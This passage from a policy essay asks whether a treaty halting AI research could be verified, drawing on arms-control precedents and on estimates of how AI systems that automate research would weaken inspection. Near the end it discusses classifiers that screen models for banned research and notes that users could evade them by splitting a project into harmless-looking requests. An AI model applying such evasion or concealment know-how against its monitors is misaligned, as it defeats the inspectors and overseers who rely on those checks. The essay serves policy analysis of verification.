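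Nobody in the American debate wanted to restrict laboratory research, which Harbour calls unverifiable, but Soviet negotiators tried to ban work closer to the laboratory. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, they presented one proposal as a concession allowing American research, but their definition of development would have banned building and testing even models and mock-ups of space-based systems. The Russian text of Article V uses a verb closer to "create" than to "develop", which makes the Soviet reading easier to understand. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without agreeing on the deep cuts in nuclear weapons they had discussed.

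American planners, by contrast, tried to loosen the limits with an experiment called Zenith Star, in which a laser in orbit would fire at accelerating rockets. The Pentagon argued in 1988 that this would not count as a test against missiles, partly because the targets would accelerate downwards rather than upwards. It also argued that the laser turned too slowly to work as a weapon, but Soviet observers couldn't have checked that from the ground. Zenith Star never flew, but the Pentagon's arguments show that seeing a test may not be enough to settle whether it broke the rules.

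The September 1987 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, which carried Pike's *Goals of the ABM Treaty*, recommended numerical thresholds as a less ambiguous way to define development. A limit on a laser's brightness, for example, would serve much the same purpose as a compute threshold, and would have the same weakness if a better design could do more damage with a dimmer laser.

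The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw. In its thirty years neither country deployed a missile defence in space. The treaty probably contributed to that, but the technology was also expensive and immature. Observation from outside the country worked well for large structures. American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that its location violated the treaty.

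### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The article doesn't mention research. A 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the negotiators left this ban out of the final text.

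Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether research is legal depends mainly on its purpose. A scientist may be allowed to grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Laboratories doing either could look almost identical, as could two clusters training the same AI model, one on permitted data and the other on banned data. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

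The Soviet government set up a large secret biological weapons programme at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit the site.

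The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The case is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers. Suppose only 1,000 of the staff understood the programme's purpose, and Pasechnik was the first of them to expose it in 15 years. That is one report in 15,000 person-years, or about a 0.007% chance per person per year. At that rate, a secret AI project of 500 people would have a 3% chance of exposure in a given year, compared with 39% if each person had a 0.1% chance of reporting it that year. Rewards, asylum and private interviews should raise the rate above the Soviet figure, since Soviet scientists had no safe way to report and could rarely travel abroad. But the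 case shows that a determined police state can keep a very large programme secret for years.

Governments later tried to add verification. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and work on biological defence. The talks collapsed, although many other governments wanted to continue.

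Soon afterwards, the New York Times reported on secret American projects that showed why verification was both necessary and difficult. In one, a Pentagon team bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. In another, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered both projects defensive and therefore legal, but inspectors who found such a bomb in another country would probably have considered it a treaty violation.

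### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned uranium, plutonium and the equipment that produces them, which IAEA inspectors could count and measure. Section T of the deal's first annex was different. It banned four kinds of work that could help someone design a bomb:

1. designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
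2. similar work on systems that detonate explosives at many points at once
3. similar work on special cameras and other equipment for studying such explosions
4. similar work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a nuclear chain reaction.

Iran could ask for permission to do the second and third kinds of work for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring. The ban on simulation had no such exception. Albright (2017) explains in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that the section closed a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by explicitly banning steps that come before a weapon.

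The ban was a response to Iran's past work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, the IAEA reported in 2011 that before the end of 2003 Iran had pursued work ranging from nuclear material to a missile warhead. The agency later concluded that Iran had also run computer models of a nuclear explosive, some as late as 2009. It relied heavily on documents and intelligence from member states, because a simulation leaves no radioactive particles for inspectors to collect.

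The dispute over verifying Section T peaked in 2017, when President Trump was deciding whether to certify that Iran was complying. The Algemeiner quoted Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, as saying that the work it covered was extremely difficult to verify because of its "lack of easy signature to spot". Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, told Reuters in an interview reported by The Tower that he lacked the "tools" to verify it. Iran had agreed to submit declarations under other sections, but not under Section T. Russia argued that checking Section T was not the IAEA's job.

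The Carnegie Endowment (2017) replied that the agency was "unambiguously charged" with checking compliance with Section T. The deal and a Security Council resolution gave it that task, and the agency's August 2017 report listed Section T among the commitments it was monitoring. This answers Russia's legal argument but not Amano's practical one, because the agency could be responsible for checking the ban and still have no good way to find a violation.

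Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* found some merit in the criticisms but considered them exaggerated. The IAEA could demand access if evidence of cheating emerged, and Section T lowered the burden of proof because the listed work was itself a violation. Iran also had a reason to cooperate, since refusal could bring back sanctions. But Albright pointed out that Iranian officials repeatedly called their military sites off limits, and INSS warned that the IAEA, Iran or the other governments could each derail a request for access.

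On paper, the procedure was stronger than the one in MIRI's draft. Iran had no veto, because five votes on an eight-member commission could settle a disagreement between Iran and the IAEA. But the process could take 24 days. Inspectors can tolerate that delay when looking for traces of uranium, which are hard to clean up, but it is far too long when the evidence is a computer file that can be deleted quickly. Inspectors also needed to know where to look before the procedure could begin.

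The IAEA never publicly reported a violation of Section T while the deal was in operation, but the agency could see so little that this is weak evidence of compliance. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran stopped allowing the deal's extra inspections in February 2021. In 2024 Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining signs of relevant computer modelling by Iranian scientists, though the purpose of the modelling was unclear. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. European governments restored UN sanctions in September, and in October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

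Section T shows that a state will sometimes accept a ban on research, but the circumstances were unusual. One country accepted the ban under heavy sanctions. The governments that imposed the ban kept their own weapons laboratories, whereas a research ban between the United States and China would have to bind both countries.

### Did non-proliferation curb research on cheaper weapons?

The nuclear treaties offer little support for the claim that the IAEA has heavily curtailed research on cheaper ways to make nuclear weapons. Some supporters of a halt make this claim and argue that the world could treat algorithmic progress in the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, but Article IV protects their right to research nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors mainly account for nuclear material. Many states have also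 accepted an additional protocol that requires them to declare some research that uses no nuclear material, but its definition of such research leaves out theoretical and basic science.

The history of uranium enrichment is further evidence against the claim. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The older method, gaseous diffusion, used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, while modern centrifuges use about 50. Enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so

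diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 = 12 million kilowatt-hours

centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kilowatt-hours.

Spread over a year, that is a fall in average power from 1.4 MW to 29 kW, and 29 kW is about what three eight-chip AI servers use. The United States had foreseen the danger, and in 1960 it persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to make their centrifuge research secret. But both countries continued the work, and in 1970, the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, they signed an agreement with Britain to enrich uranium together using centrifuges. A. Q. Khan later took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

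Scientists have also continued to study laser enrichment. In 2000 South Korean researchers used lasers to enrich tiny amounts of uranium, in one case to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA learned of the experiments only in 2004, when South Korea declared them after accepting the additional protocol. The United States classified an Australian laser process as secret in 2001, then licensed a commercial plant to use it in 2012.

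Countries that already had nuclear weapons kept designing new ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions, which seismometers can detect, but it has never come into force. During the negotiations, India also wanted to ban computer simulation and other laboratory work on weapons, but the nuclear powers refused. Again the negotiators chose to ban the step that other countries could observe.

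National secrecy laws, export controls and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons probably discouraged some research. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to enrich uranium cheaply in a basement, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the restrictions and how much to the physical difficulty of enrichment. However cheap enrichment becomes, a simple uranium bomb still needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which governments can try to control. This gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors lack, because nobody knows of a comparable minimum number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI system.

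### What missing publications can reveal

A halt in publication can be evidence of secret research. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and an American journal published the result. In early 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how other physicists had responded. He found no responses, and noticed that the leading American researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

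He was right about the Americans. Since 1940, American journals had been sending papers on nuclear fission to a committee of scientists that could ask authors to delay publication. It is less clear how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in September 1942.

Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the first year after its discovery, and then the best-known authors all stopped publishing at the same time. AI companies have no such record of openness. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training compute, data and methods, partly for competitive reasons. If a company like that publishes nothing about a new training method, outsiders can infer very little from its silence.

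Suppose inspectors follow 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 have joined a covert project and stopped publishing. If 2% of the other 9,900 also stop for ordinary reasons, 298 researchers are silent, and about a third of them are in the project. If half of the others publish nothing anyway, 5,050 are silent, and only 2% of them are in the project. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence is more useful evidence against a university department, where most researchers publish, than against a secretive company. Sudden silence would also be informative from a company such as DeepSeek, which described the training of its V3 model in detail.

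A research ban would weaken this evidence further. MIRI's draft would forbid publishing restricted research, so researchers who obeyed the ban and those who secretly broke it would both stop writing about new training methods. Inspectors would have to look for researchers who also stopped publishing on permitted subjects or attending conferences. A state that anticipated this could tell its scientists to keep publishing on permitted subjects.

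At best, this evidence shows that something may be happening. Flerov learned that the Americans probably had a programme, but not where it was or how far it had got. Inspectors could use a similar clue to decide whom to interview. They would find more such clues under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because a laboratory that stops publishing is easier to notice when everyone is expected to publish.

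## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Most ways of finding a covert project rely on the people in it, who may talk to inspectors, change jobs or suddenly stop publishing. Scher points out that AI research currently requires both human experts and chips, but will require only chips once AI models are good enough at research. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Barnett likewise thinks restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

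### Checks that depend on people

If each of the 50 people on a covert project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the project has a 39% chance of being exposed that year. If AI systems replace all but two of them, the chance falls to 2%. People still have to buy, install and cool the chips, but a technician who maintains the servers may not know what they are computing.

Interviews would also become less useful for finding secret projects. Inspectors could question every known expert, get honest answers, and still miss a project that employs none of them. Recruitment would stop providing clues too. Barnett notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would currently struggle to hire the best of them in secret. A government that used copies of a model to do the research wouldn't need to hire them.

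The threat of punishment would also matter less. Scher's guess that a ban would cut research to 1–10% of its former level assumes that most people obey the law. If AI systems do the work, a few people willing to break the law might be enough to keep research going, because the amount of illegal research depends mainly on how many chips they have.

### When running a model becomes research

MIRI's draft lets people keep running models that existed before the halt. Barnett explains that this would be allowed because those models aren't "catastrophically dangerous". But he defines that term to include any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. The permission therefore makes sense only while existing models are fairly poor at AI research, and Barnett doesn't say how much help counts as substantial.

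Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, they have 1.28 terabytes in total, just enough to hold such a model, so the cluster could run one.

It is less clear how much research such a cluster could do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the hardware used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If that hardware is 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is Barnett's range for training a frontier model, 16 H100s could run between a few dozen and several hundred copies. But the first AI systems that can match human experts may take thousands of seconds to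 do what an expert does in one. In that case, the whole cluster would do less work than a single expert. A covert project would then need more chips at first, but fewer as the models became more efficient.

### How much research AI systems did in 2026

AI companies report large changes in how their researchers work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the main figures available by September:

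- Anthropic reported that the amount of code each of its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
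- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast research is progressing. Extra code may not lead to better models, and a 100-fold increase could start from a tiny share. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, but these are also self-assessments. None of these measures shows that the overall pace of AI research has doubled.

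METR also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and it kept producing gains for longer as spending rose. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are only suggestive. If they are typical, a covert project in mid-2026 could not have bought steady algorithmic progress just by running its models for longer.

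Cunningham and colleagues then tried to work out whether AI's contribution was large enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and Denain's work on placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their condition for such an acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

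The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is taken to be 1. A model gains 6.5 index points when compute or efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Progress therefore accelerates if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

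They estimated the actual gain at no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. If productivity has since quadrupled, then

gain per point = 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

They conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

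This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, while research inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If productivity rose only 1.4-fold to twofold, as METR's survey suggests, the gain per point would be 2–4%, which is below either threshold.

### Could research progress quickly on fixed hardware?

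Forethought argues that it could. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The result depends on a parameter r, the number of times software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research effort to date doubles. In its model,

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

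If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows. Forethought estimates from past data that r is between 1 and 4. It lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments.

The table applies that range to a dangerous capability that takes 1,000 times as much training compute as a treaty allows. If each doubling in software halves the compute needed, as the table assumes, the capability can be trained within the treaty's limit after about ten doublings. Forethought gives one month as an example of how long the first doubling might take after full automation, and estimates that software was doubling about every six months in early 2025.

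| r | First doubling takes one month | First doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | More than 500 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 20 months |

A halt can therefore fail even without an explosion. At r = 1, progress is steady, but the threshold still fails within five years. Even at r = 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought warns anyone planning a pause to allow for this. A small covert project would probably start more slowly than either column assumes, because doubling every six months was the pace of the whole field.

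#### Whether chips would limit the researchers

AI systems doing research would still need to run experiments. Forethought thinks smaller experiments could be enough, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But some past progress came from methods that only work at large scale, and researchers with fixed hardware would find fewer of those.

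*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well researchers' work can replace experiments. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

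The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible. A second estimate, which measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs it could support, was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The plausibility of an explosion therefore depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas near full scale.

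The data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and they warn that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

If full-scale experiments are essential, fixed hardware would severely limit a small project. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete one experiment at 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer if they also had to run the AI researchers. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s could complete 300 a year, so this limit gives much less protection against a state with a large secret data centre.

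#### Capability, efficiency and teamwork

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, and the same compute has to cover more tasks if only capability does.

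An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one would occur. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to a halt, because Tadepalli leaves out limits on training and experiments. His model considers only the compute used to run AI researchers, which MIRI's draft would largely leave available. But the model does suggest how a halt could work. If inspectors stopped anyone from training models that could take over more research tasks, existing models would eventually be held back by the tasks they couldn't do. This protection would be weak if states signed the agreement after AI could already do nearly everything.

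Adding AI researchers also helps only if they can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economic models usually ignore this limit. Some experiments can't start until others finish. A million copies of one model may also repeat each other's work or share the same blind spots. AI systems can share code and results more easily than people can, but the number that can usefully work together at once is still limited.

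Trammell describes three possibilities. If better methods of dividing work keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, an explosion can occur as in the usual models. If the methods improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Even then, a fixed threshold would eventually fail. The limit on dividing work would also matter less to a project with a few hundred AI researchers than to a state that could run a million.

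Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured scale-dependent improvements because compute was growing. They also suggest that AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed hardware might instead develop methods suited to small training runs.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the evidence on both sides of the debate is weaker than most people realise. Trammell suggests giving different-sized teams of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what team size extra agents stop helping. Negotiators could use such tests to judge how much research a hidden cluster might do.

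### Keeping AI systems from doing banned research

Governments could try to prevent anyone from building a model that is good at AI research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a certain level on tests of AI research. But nobody can reliably determine the most a model can do, and further training might give it the missing skills. Limiting code would also make models worse at ordinary programming.

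This approach can't deal with models that already exist. Deleting them wouldn't reassure rivals, because training leaves copies of a model on many chips and developers save many intermediate versions. A developer could also extract a copy from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

A second defence is to stop capable models from spreading. Companies could improve their security, and governments could discourage them from releasing model parameters. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Once a model's parameters are public, governments can't recover every copy.

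Inspectors could instead allow monitored chips to run only approved models. To get a model approved, a developer might remove research material from its training data, make it "unlearn" research skills or train it to refuse such work. None of these methods is reliable yet. Inspectors would also need proof of which model the chips were running, which is hard to get with today's proprietary hardware and software. Scher notes that the closest precedent, digital rights management for films and software, has a poor record.

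If capable models stay in use, inspectors could use automated classifiers to check users' requests and the models' tool use and answers for signs of banned research. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse, so extending them to banned AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. A user might also divide a banned project into requests that look like ordinary programming.

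Approved lists and screening work only on monitored chips. Because running a model takes so few chips, inspectors would have to find nearly all the relevant clusters, including small ones. Barnett thinks this would be very difficult and that it would be far easier not to train such models.

Governments would therefore need to act early, but they may not get a clear warning. Forethought suggests that companies agree to take precautions before letting AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times its recent pace. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification. A limit on speed could therefore miss self-amplification that has already begun, and could raise a false alarm when progress is rapid for other reasons.

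Automation does make inspection easier in one way, because closely monitoring AI systems, as Scher observes, meets fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. An inspector could log everything a model writes without following a researcher or searching her computer. Inspectors might also find an idea in the logs before anyone tested it, whereas a human researcher can keep an idea to herself.

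Privacy would remain a problem, because screening a model's work also means screening what its users type. Logging also wouldn't help with a hidden cluster. As AI systems take over research, inspectors could learn more about the work on declared chips, but fewer people would be able to tip them off about undeclared ones.
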